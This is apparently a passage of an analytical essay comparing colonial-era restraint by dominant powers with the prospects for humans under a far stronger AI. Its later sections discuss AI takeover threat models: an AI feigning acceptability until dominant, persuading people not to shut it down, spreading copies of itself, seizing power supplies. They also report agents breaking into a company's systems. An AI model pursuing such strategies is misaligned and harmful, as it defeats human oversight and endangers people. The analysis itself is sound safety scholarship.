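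According to World History Encyclopedia's *Spanish Requirement*, the Spaniards often read the Requirement only in Spanish, from far enough away to be safe from missiles. The introduction to Palacios Rubios's text in *Documents of Colonization* adds that they sometimes read it to sleeping villages. Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, who carried the document on an expedition in 1514, read it in a village whose people had fled. He wrote that he suggested keeping it until they had someone in a cage who could learn it at leisure. Bartolomé de las Casas, a settler who became a friar and the best-known defender of the conquered peoples, said he did not know whether to laugh or cry.

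The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* describes the Requirement as closer to a ceremonial object than a legal document, but the notary's certificate suggests it was both. A commander didn't need a certificate to persuade the people in front of him, though he might need one if the king's council or a churchman later asked whether his war had been just. The Athenian envoys at Melos refused to discuss justice but argued with people who understood them and could answer, whereas the Spaniards justified their conquest at length without needing their listeners to hear.

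### Spain argues with itself

In January 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at the University of Salamanca, lectured on whether Spain had any just title to the Americas. He argued that the inhabitants had been the true owners of their lands before the Spaniards arrived, and that discovering them gave Spain no more right to rule them than they would have had to rule Spain if they had discovered it. He also argued that the pope had no civil power over unbelievers, so they did nothing wrong by ignoring him, which removed the basis of the Requirement. Vitoria dismissed the consent that some inhabitants had apparently given, because they had agreed out of fear and ignorance while facing armed men.

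But Vitoria also listed reasons that could justify a war. He thought Spaniards had a right to travel, trade and preach peacefully, and could defend that right by force. They could also use force to protect converts, help allies, and rescue people from human sacrifice. The list was broad enough that a conqueror could usually find a pretext on it.

That November the king, Charles V, ordered the head of Vitoria's friary to stop such discussions and collect any papers about them. He evidently thought a theologian's opinion could hurt him. He also had to consider the papacy, since his claim to the Americas rested on a papal grant of 1493. In 1537 Pope Paul III had declared that the peoples there were fully human and must keep their liberty and property. Charles objected to a related order that threatened enslavers with excommunication, and the pope withdrew it.

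Charles nevertheless went on to limit the conquerors' power. Many settlers lived off encomiendas, grants that entitled them to labour and tribute from a particular group of Native people. The New Laws of 1542 banned the enslavement of Native people, forbade new encomiendas, and returned existing ones to the crown when their holders died. Las Casas had campaigned for such laws. Charles also had selfish reasons to want them, because hereditary encomiendas might have produced a nobility that he could not control from Europe, and because the deaths of labourers reduced tribute.

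In Mexico officials suspended the most contested parts of the laws to avoid a revolt. In Peru the settlers revolted under Gonzalo Pizarro, half-brother of the country's conqueror, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. Charles had already revoked the ban on inheriting encomiendas in October 1545. His forces defeated and executed Pizarro in 1548, but he did not restore the ban. The prohibition on new enslavement survived, though settlers often evaded it.

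Teaching American History's version of Palacios Rubios attributes the crown's failure to impose limits to distance, poor communications and the crown's need for colonial wealth. The revolt against the New Laws points to another cause. Charles could lose Peru to the people the laws harmed, while those they protected could do little for him if he kept the laws.

In April 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel had decided how to carry them out justly. Las Casas and the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued before it at Valladolid that year and the next. Sepúlveda defended war on four grounds: the Native peoples' idolatry and other sins, their supposedly inferior nature, the need to protect victims of human sacrifice, and the ease of converting people after subduing them. Las Casas replied by reading a long treatise aloud over five days. He held that Native peoples were as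 rational as anyone else and that missionaries should persuade them peacefully. As far as historians know, the judges never gave a collective verdict.

It is hard to think of another conquering ruler who, like Charles V, stopped to ask whether he should be conquering. But the pause he ordered was incomplete. While his panel deliberated on the question, Pedro de Valdivia was founding towns on Mapuche land in southern Chile. Spain resumed licensing new expeditions later in the decade. In 1573 Philip II, Charles's son, issued rules that told explorers to prefer peaceful methods and to call what they did "pacification" instead of "conquest".

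The dispute changed Spanish law, and a few of the changes mattered to the people under it. A Mexican village could sue its encomienda holder in a royal court, and many did. But the critics did not get Spain to withdraw, though Vitoria's arguments against Spain's titles might have led to that conclusion.

### Treaties and relative power

The United States dealt with Native nations by treaty. Colonial powers used treaties because they could not defeat Native nations in war, according to Plains Humanities, even though treaties seem to give consent a much larger place. *The Historical Context Preceding Treaty Negotiation in the 1820s*, by Cochran and Boles, reports that leaders around the Great Lakes had learned to exploit the rivalry between European powers and knew that Europeans respected their military strength.

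The new republic often failed to keep its side of these agreements. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how settlers moved onto land that treaties protected. The government feared a war and sent soldiers under Josiah Harmar to evict them, but more settlers kept coming. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and others had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations. In 1791 a Native army killed more than 600 American soldiers in Ohio. At that time the United States had practical reasons to negotiate.

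After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting Native resistance, and the settler population kept growing. Plains Humanities reports that treaties then became a means of acquiring land, and that American negotiators often obtained consent only through fraud and duress.

Arthur Spirling's *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012) measures this change. Spirling, a political scientist, digitised nearly 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to score how similar their language was. He found that a single scale was enough to capture the differences between them, and used well-known examples and the words in the documents to work out what it meant. The scale ran from treaties that demanded little from the Native signatories to harsh ones that made them cede land and resources.

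Spirling wanted to test the effect of an 1871 law. Under that law, quoted in American Indian magazine's *1871*, the United States would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation with which it could make treaties, though Congress promised to honour the roughly 368 already ratified. The government went on making agreements with tribes, but the House of Representatives now had a say in them as well as the Senate. Spirling found little sign that this made the terms better or worse. In his summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014), he writes that the terms had become harsher about fifty years earlier, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker side when the gap in power is overwhelming.

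The timing is good evidence for the realist account, and it doesn't depend on what anyone claimed to be doing. But cotton also made southern land more valuable in the 1820s, so the United States wanted more from Native nations as well as being more able to take it. The treaties' wording also leaves out how negotiators got the signatures and whether the government paid what it promised. Spirling's conclusion about institutions may be too broad as well. The reform of 1871 changed which Americans took part in making agreements but not Native nations' means of enforcing them, so it can't show whether an institution with the power to enforce them would have helped.

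### The Cherokee cases

The Cherokees tried to use American institutions for this purpose. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a bilingual newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, which reprinted the argument that their treaties assumed they would live permanently on their fathers' land. Georgia wanted the land, where prospectors had found gold, and extended its laws over it. In 1830 Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to negotiate the removal of eastern tribes to the west. The bill passed the House by only five votes, after a large petition campaign against it in the northern states.

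The Cherokees sued Georgia in the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court decided it could not hear the case because the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The next year it heard an appeal from Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. The Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

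Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to support it. He wrote to a friend that the decision had been stillborn because the Court could not make Georgia obey. Worcester stayed in prison for another ten months, until he accepted a pardon from the governor. Most of Jackson's voters wanted removal, so he lost little by not enforcing the ruling, and he did not want to quarrel with Georgia while South Carolina was defying federal tariffs.

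Even so, the administration wanted a treaty. In December 1835 its agents got one at New Echota from a small group of Cherokees who had no authority to sign for the nation. The principal chief, John Ross, presented the Senate with a protest in the names of more than 15,000 people, roughly the nation's whole population. In May 1836 the Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, and it would have failed if one senator had changed sides. Two years later, soldiers rounded up the Cherokees and held them in camps before the journey west. A common estimate is that about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

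The US government could force the Cherokees out without their signature, but it needed one to get the treaty through the Senate. Getting it took several years and an offer of $5 million. Other Americans' opinions delayed removal and made it more expensive, but did not stop it. The Cherokees' opinion counted mainly when it reached American voters and senators.

The treaties are still legally valid, as Origins' *Treaties and Sovereign Performances, from Westphalia to Standing Rock* points out. *Indian Canon Originalism*, a law review note, discusses the method the Supreme Court has had for interpreting them since 1832, which is that judges should read a treaty as the Native people who signed it would have understood it. In 1980 the Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken from them in 1877. The Sioux have refused the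 money because they want the land.

A government that makes promises it doesn't intend to keep can therefore bind successors who obey their courts, though this did not help the people whom the government moved in 1838. Finnemore describes the same process of binding in international institutions.

### What abolition cost Britain

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best counterexample to the realist account. The trade was profitable, its victims could not threaten Britain, and the Royal Navy had no equal. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count such an action as moral only if its defenders justified it on moral grounds and it left the state's own citizens worse off overall.

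In the fifteen years before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and by the end of that period British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Over the next sixty years Britain bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them end theirs too. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year.

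| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05% |

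The items add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders.

Most of the estimated cost to Britain is business that it gave up or lost, so the total depends on how large British trade would have been without abolition, which nobody can know precisely. Directly suppressing the slave trade took only 0.05 per cent of national income. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent in development aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. Stopping other people's slave trade cost Britain, with its dominant navy, much less than giving up its own.

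Britain's anti-slavery patrols still took up scarce ships. At their peak, around 1850, they occupied more than 14 per cent of the fleet, according to new archival work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but the patrols had only a modest effect on the size of the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but their figure includes the trade that ended because Britain pressured Brazil and Cuba into enforcing their own bans.

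Britain used force against Brazil, but not against the United States. In 1841 and again in 1858 it tried to stop slavers who were using the American flag, and both times it backed down when the United States objected.

### Why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape think that neither realism nor liberal institutionalism explains the campaign, because Britain gained no noticeable wealth or power from it and international law mostly hindered it. They also reject the constructivist explanation that a belief in universal human dignity had spread between countries. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century but did nothing about it.

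In their account, Protestant Dissenters such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who stood outside the Church of England, forced the issue. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established church, which discriminated against them at home. Many believed that God would punish England if slavery continued. In Hurd's terms, fear of God's punishment is closer to coercion than to legitimacy, though the Dissenters expected the punishment only because they thought slavery was wrong.

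The Dissenters were never close to a majority. They succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". Logrolling usually means trading votes, but the abolitionists in Parliament agreed on little besides slavery and had nothing to trade. Politicians supported them because the cause was popular. Abolishing the slave trade in 1807 let a ruling class that had suppressed most reform groups show that it could respond to the public, at less risk than widening the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, more than the gap between the main parties, which ranged from 4 to 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed to cut the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar.

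In ending slavery, British rulers were seeking legitimacy from their own public, not from the enslaved. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions for emancipation, with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of people who could vote.

Historians still disagree about why Britain abolished its slave trade. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, describes a general consensus that Britain acted for economic reasons, a view that comes from Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). But Radburn writes in the same collection of short essays that the Atlantic slave system was thriving and profitable when the British campaign began in 1787. Kaufmann and Pape also reject as discredited Williams's claim that the sugar colonies were already declining. The economic explanation for abolition in 1807 therefore looks weak.

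Economic interest does more to explain the end of slavery itself. Leon Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had had revolts. Ablan suggests that revolts made slaves less valuable, so owners had less to lose. If so, enslaved people influenced Parliament by making slavery less profitable, as well as through any effect they had on British consciences.

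A wish for prestige may also have contributed to British abolition. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, argues that after Britain lost its American colonies, some of its rulers came to see abolition as a fitting aim for the empire, and that in 1807 Parliament wanted to deny the Americans "moral capital" because Congress was about to ban slave imports. Such capital would have value only because other people care about right and wrong. Britain's gain abroad was doubtful, since the French and Americans suspected that its patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. Individual politicians probably had mixed motives. McGregor's thesis on Lord Palmerston, who directed much of the campaign, finds a sense of moral duty, imperial interest and sincere humanitarian feeling.

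Gwee and Tan provide the most direct evidence on why Britain persisted. They studied how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the patrols, and found that ideology explained the votes better than anything else. The votes may have reflected constituents' wishes rather than members' own beliefs, but either way some people in Britain were willing to pay for a moral aim.

### Whose approval counted?

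Spanish kings had to answer to churchmen and to settlers who could rebel, and the papal grant mattered in their dealings with other European rulers. Grewe's account of how Spain shaped the law to justify its conquests describes an argument among Europeans. Once they had no foreign rival to worry about, American presidents had to answer to Congress, voters and, to some extent, courts. British governments mainly had to answer to voters and petitioners at home.

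Dominant states did sometimes take weaker peoples into account. Tlaxcala, a state whose soldiers had made the conquest of Mexico possible, kept its own government and never became a settler's encomienda, though the Spaniards broke some of their promises to it. Around 1560 Peruvian settlers offered Philip II money to make their encomiendas permanent. Native lords, represented by Las Casas, offered more to prevent it, and the king never made the sale. These groups had soldiers or money that the crown wanted. Similarly, the nations around the Great Lakes had warriors whom the United States feared.

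Others appealed to the dominant state's public in terms it already accepted. The Cherokees cited treaties and the Constitution. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in London in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it, presenting himself as a Christian and a loyal subject. These appeals worked only as far as the public was willing to listen, and nobody had to ask the rest of the enslaved what they wanted. In 1833 Parliament paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves, who were required to keep working for their former masters as "apprentices".

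Advocates for the weak also had aims of their own. Las Casas once recommended bringing African slaves to the Caribbean to spare its inhabitants, and later regretted it. Dissenters knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile workers. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861, partly in the name of ending the slave trade there. ITUC-Africa, a federation of African trade unions, recently objected to a claim that Britain "led the fight to end slavery", partly because colonial rule over Africans followed.

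Powerful states also decided who was entitled to a say. *Another 'double movement'* (Clark, 2001) describes the "standard of civilization" that Europeans had developed by about 1900. To be a full member of international society, a country such as China had to protect foreigners' lives and property, have a suitable government, and follow European diplomatic practice and law. A people who failed this test could still object to their treatment, but their objections did not have the standing of a government's.

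### How much can a few cases show?

The British case is enough to refute a strong form of realism, in which states never sacrifice much for people who can neither help nor harm them. It doesn't tell us how often dominant states make such sacrifices, and the little evidence there is suggests that they rarely do. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because they knew of no state that had sacrificed more in this way, and they found no other case that clearly met their standard. They also admit that they can't test their theory on the evidence they used to build it.

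Legitimacy may have constrained Spain and the United States more than it appears. We don't know how Spain would have behaved without its theologians, or how much earlier Georgia would have taken the land if nobody in Washington had objected. These cases are also unusual because the arguments about them were so fully recorded. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to control the nutmeg trade. Its directors mildly reproached the governor, but the Dutch held no debate like Spain's at Valladolid. Historians who study mainly the conquests that provoked famous debates will overestimate how much conquerors worried about being in the wrong.

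The cases are also not independent of each other. Montesinos, Vitoria, the missionaries who went to prison in Georgia and the British Dissenters all belonged to a Christian tradition which held that the conquered and enslaved had souls and could reason. Conquerors and slave owners came from the same tradition, so it did not guarantee restraint. But the critics' arguments worked, when they did, because enough people on the strong side already believed that the victims mattered to God. We can't learn from these cases what would have restrained a conqueror whose people had no such belief.

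## Would a vastly stronger AI need humans to accept its power?

The peoples that Spain, Britain and the United States dominated mostly had something those states wanted, such as labour, soldiers or land. An AI might not want anything that people could refuse to give.

Suppose an AI pursues its own goals, which nobody can change, and has more power over humanity than any state has over another. All the world's governments together could not defeat it or switch it off. It would need people to accept its rule only if those who thought its rule was wrong could withhold something it wanted or make ruling harder. Whether they could would depend on the AI's goals and rivals, which its strength does not determine.

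No such AI exists. Today's systems run on computers that people own and supply with electricity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. They also think that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so improving AI depends less on people than it did. As evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules to get a reward, they cite reports of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was able to move to contain the agents because people still control the machines.

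An AI that expected to become dominant would have good reason to seem acceptable until it did. Rendall and colleagues think it might persuade people to leave it running. They also repeat a suggestion that it could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them take over the world. Bismarck took similar care to justify himself while other powers could still have stopped Prussia.

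### When enforcement stays cheap

In the earlier example, restraint yielded more than domination in the long run only because enforcing domination used up 4 a year at first, and that amount kept rising. Suppose instead that an AI can watch everyone and stop resistance with its own machines, so that enforcement uses up a constant 1 a year. Domination then yields 10 − 1 = 9 a year, while restraint still yields 5 − 1 = 4. After ten years, domination has yielded 90 and restraint 40.

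The AI's patience no longer helps the weak, because domination is worth more than restraint by the same ratio whatever the yearly discount factor is. If a gain is worth 0.8 times as much for each year of delay, domination is worth 9 ÷ 0.2 = 45 and restraint is worth 20. Restraint would win if enforcement took a constant amount above 6 from domination's gains each year. If enforcement took 1 in the first year and 0.1 more each year after that, domination would still yield more than restraint every year for fifty years, and the AI could use that time to look for methods of enforcement that take less.

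Human rulers find enforcement difficult partly because they rely on soldiers and officials, who expect pay and may change sides. An AI could use copies of itself instead. People might still resist it by sabotaging power lines, for example, and the Afghans showed that a poor country can outlast several great powers. But those powers could withdraw when the war stopped being worth fighting, and their publics grew tired of it. An AI would have no other home to withdraw to and no voters pressing it to leave.

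An AI far better than humans at persuasion would have a great deal of what Carr called power over opinion, so it might also make people like being ruled. Finnemore's argument about seeking acceptance depends on others being able to refuse it. If an AI could produce acceptance whenever that was useful, seeking it would give people no power.

### Why an AI might leave people something

The most detailed argument that an AI would hold back out of self-interest is in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by the economist Henry Thompson. He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it.

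He begins with an AI that a government can still punish. Stealing is cheaper than buying, so the AI steals unless it expects punishment, and it expects punishment only if punishing it would cost people less than the theft. Suppose a theft costs people 8. If punishing the AI costs them 5, they will do it, so the AI buys its zinc. If punishing it costs 10, they won't, so the AI steals. Even with a government in charge, people would put up with some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

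Next he makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area, so people can move. An AI that takes everything gains a lot once, then earns less in every later year because people have taken some of their productive capacity elsewhere. It could instead "skim", taking little enough that people find it better to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking everything yields 20 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while skimming yields 9 every year. If a year's delay cuts a gain to 0.8 of its value, skimming is worth 45 in total and taking everything is worth 20 + 8 = 28, so the AI skims. If the yearly factor is 0.5, skimming is worth 18 and taking everything is worth 22, so the AI takes everything. The two are equal at a factor of about 0.61.

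Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The AI in charge of the refuge only has to steal less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc.

People may have nowhere to go, because one AI has outgrown its rivals or because the AIs have agreed to return anyone who flees. The arithmetic stays the same, but for a different reason. If the AI takes everything, people lose the incentive to produce, so next year there is less to take. A patient AI therefore taxes them but leaves enough to keep them working. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler secure enough to expect future revenue has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity. In this version people make no choices, and how much they keep depends on the AI.

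Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, since software can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against trying to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the near future. If a system like that became very powerful, it would have more reason to take everything at once. He also suggests that an AI might limit itself, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would produce more. This is close to Ikenberry's bargain and has the same weakness, because nobody could stop the AI from raising the tax later. People would have to judge its promise by its record.

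In Thompson's last version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs can reach the same people and none can count on finding anything left. Here people can act first, by choosing to produce only enough to live on. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 5. It will pay if the zinc is still worth at least 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 per cent, as much to it after the delay. Otherwise it ignores people, who are left with very little. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

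This argument assumes that the AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but can't force them to work. Conquerors who met people unwilling to produce a surplus for them often forced them to, as Spanish settlers did under the encomienda. Thompson also ranks the AI's options differently in the two cases where people have no refuge. When the AI can tax people every year, he assumes it gains more by stealing from people who have lost the will to produce than by trading fairly. When it has only one chance, he assumes it gains more by trading fairly than by stealing from people who produce only for themselves. If he had kept the first ranking, the AI would never pay in advance. Most people today also can't live on what they produce themselves, and depend on farms, mines and power stations that an AI could seize.

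### What if it doesn't want what people make?

Both the taxing AI and the AI that pays in advance want what people produce. Thompson defends this in a footnote, arguing that even an AI better than people at mining zinc might prefer to use its computing power for something harder, such as interstellar engineering, and leave the mining to people.

History partly supports this. Charles V expected to collect tribute from the Americas for generations, so he had a reason to keep Native workers alive, while many of his settlers wanted to get rich quickly and go home. This closely matches Olson's distinction. But an interest in output protects workers only if they are hard to replace. British sugar planters in the Caribbean owned their workers outright, yet for most of the eighteenth century deaths outnumbered births among the enslaved in most of their colonies, and the planters bought replacements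 from slave ships. On the Banda Islands, the Dutch East India Company wanted the nutmeg but not the Bandanese, so it brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere to grow it.

An AI could replace people with machines. A patient AI would have more reason to do so than an impatient one, because mines that run without people take a large investment to build but produce for a long time. So the patience that protects people in Thompson's model could also lead an AI to make them unnecessary. The model excludes this possibility because it treats people as the only source of zinc.

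Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them in passing, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But however strong their reason, they could pay only if they had something the AI wanted. The Native lords of Peru could outbid the settlers because Philip II wanted money. An AI that could make or take anything people had would not need their money. Thompson is right that misalignment and strength don't by themselves guarantee disaster, but his argument is little reassurance about an AI that no longer needs people.

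### Would rights for AIs make peace pay?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to change the relationship before any AI becomes that strong. In Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the danger comes from AIs that want different things from us, can plan, and are powerful enough to attack with some hope of success. Under today's law an AI is its company's property, and the company can delete or retrain it at will. Such an AI has a reason to resist, and people who know this have a reason to act first. The two authors give both sides' payoffs in invented units, with humans' first:

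| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be switched off would solve the problem. People would give up something valuable by granting it and get nothing directly in return, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it later. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would also fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

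They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side. An attack gains the attacker at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more from trading than it could have from attacking. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. For example, when researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade, the recipients became more likely to vote for peace.

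The calculation ignores that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just increase the number of deals needed before peace was worth more, but it could mean that peace never is. If each deal is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Peace is worth more only if the factor is above 0.9994. A factor that high might still be realistic, because an AI could make thousands of deals a day, so each would come only slightly later than the last and lose hardly any value.

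Trade also doesn't make war impossible. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so peace requires each to believe that the other has chosen it. The two authors therefore want people to grant the rights early, while they could still exploit AIs without much risk, because a gesture that gives something up is easier to believe. They are asking humanity to make Ikenberry's bargain while it is still the stronger side. But Ikenberry's winner can expect its partners to go on needing the institutions it built, while an AI might stop needing the ones humans build.

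The trade can continue only if human labour stays useful to AIs. To show when it would, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its machines, because its own chip time is worth more when used to find primes. Economists call this comparative advantage.

The argument from comparative advantage fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live. Suppose a repair takes a robot 1 unit of energy and 2 hours of chip time, while a human mechanic uses 10 units of energy, mostly in food and heating, and no chip time. An AI short of chips would hire the mechanic, but one short of energy would use the robot and would rather have the mechanic's 10 units for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the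 world's power supply and let people starve. Even if the AI did hire people, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the pay would be enough to live on.

The Cherokees are a discouraging precedent for relying on trade to keep the peace. Georgians could have continued trading with them, but they wanted the land more. Trade gives a strong party a reason for peace only if it couldn't gain more by taking the land or other resources its partner depends on.

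### How much could people threaten?

Trade gives people leverage because an AI would lose something by ending it. People would also have leverage if they could damage the AI in a war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting would be worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so peace would leave another 20 per cent to divide. A much stronger AI might have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 per cent. Fighting would be worth about 98 per cent of the total to it, so people could hope for only about 2 per cent in a settlement. They would also need the AI to keep its word as it grew stronger. American treaties with Native nations got harsher as the United States gained power.

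Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to make an attack on people less attractive to an AI. A system for shutting AIs down could deter them even if it worked only some of the time. People could also prepare to wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, since losing the chips would probably harm an AI more than it would harm people. Both measures resemble nuclear deterrence. They don't depend on the AI or anyone else thinking that people have a right to survive, and they stop working once the AI can find and disable them.

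The two authors concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. They admit that rights could help a moderately powerful AI get rich and become overwhelmingly strong, so they would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. People could enforce these duties only if they stayed strong enough to punish an AI that broke them.

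One reply to the realist objection that law only reflects power is that companies, judges and police work under governments that enforce the law, unlike states in their dealings with each other. This is a good reply, but it shows only that law can change how people treat AIs, not that it can restrain an AI stronger than the courts.

### Property among the strong

Several AIs might still want laws among themselves, and some people hope those laws would cover humans too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that humans own anything. Stealing from humans would not make an AI look like a thief to other AIs, just as taking eggs from a hen does not make a man look like a thief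 to other people. They add that until fairly recently, humans often ignored the property of people from other cultures.

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court had to choose between two sets of white claimants to land in Illinois, one whose title came from a purchase from Native nations and one whose title came from the United States government. The Court decided for the government's buyer. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that discovery had given European governments title to American land that held against other European governments, while the inhabitants kept only a right to live there and could not sell to whomever they chose. Vitoria had rejected this argument nearly three centuries earlier. The rule settled property disputes among the colonisers without needing the consent of the people who lived on the land.

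This fits the colonial cases, in which conquerors mostly justified themselves to their own side or to rivals they respected, and the weak gained when some of those people took up their cause. An AI's audience might consist only of other AIs. But the colonial audience was never unanimous. The missionaries in Georgia and the British Dissenters belonged to the strong side and thought that its victims counted. The argument about the hen assumes that no AI would think this way about people, and whether that is true depends on whether AIs keep any of the values they learn from humans.

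The hen in the example also belongs to the farmer who takes the eggs, so a stranger who took them would be stealing from him. People might be safe from most AIs if one powerful AI claimed them, as a protectorate was safe from empires other than its own. But these people would depend entirely on what that AI wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to be able to inspect each other's minds, or to redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. This would remove a reason for restraint that human states have. States can't see a strong state's intentions directly, so they watch how it treats the weak, as neutral Greek cities watched Athens. If AIs could see each other's intentions, watching one treat people cruelly would not help the others predict how it would treat them.

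The two authors argue that human ownership would not last by imagining a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They claim that the people of the city would take over, though they don't claim to know how. The comparison is a little hasty, because weak people do sometimes keep what stronger people could take. The elderly own a great deal, and younger people mostly leave it alone. But old people can vote, and the young expect to be old themselves one day. The Melians tried to persuade Athens that it too might one day be weak, and a superintelligence would have even less reason than Athens to believe this about itself.

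### One AI, several, or a state that commands one

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a single AI would use an early lead to control the whole world, though they find the question hard to judge. Rival AIs might also merge, or build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. In either case, people would have nowhere to flee and no rival power to enlist against their ruler. What they kept would depend on whether the AI still found them useful and whether it cared about them.

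Having several lasting rival AIs would be better for people in some conditions. Native American leaders around the Great Lakes did well while European powers competed for their help. Siam, now Thailand, lost a good deal of territory but stayed independent between British and French colonies, partly because each empire preferred this to having the other next door. But rivals can cooperate at the expense of the weak. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African coasts, and no African government took part.

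How the rivals divide the world also matters. In Thompson's model, each AI holds its own area, so its subjects can flee to a rival's. If every AI could reach everyone, each would want to take what it could before the others did.

In the third situation, the AI obeys a government. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such an advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy in which it gives the orders. Other states might foresee this and attack first, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late.

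The evidence from dominant states applies most directly when people control the AI, because they would still make the decisions and could still judge an action wrong. But they would depend on other people less than any rulers before them. Jackson had to get a treaty through the Senate, and British politicians needed the Dissenters' votes, but a leader whose AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers might get by without legislators or voters. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. The same independence could also let a well-meaning ruler protect the weak. With an AI to enforce the New Laws, Charles V would not have had to give in to the settlers of Peru.

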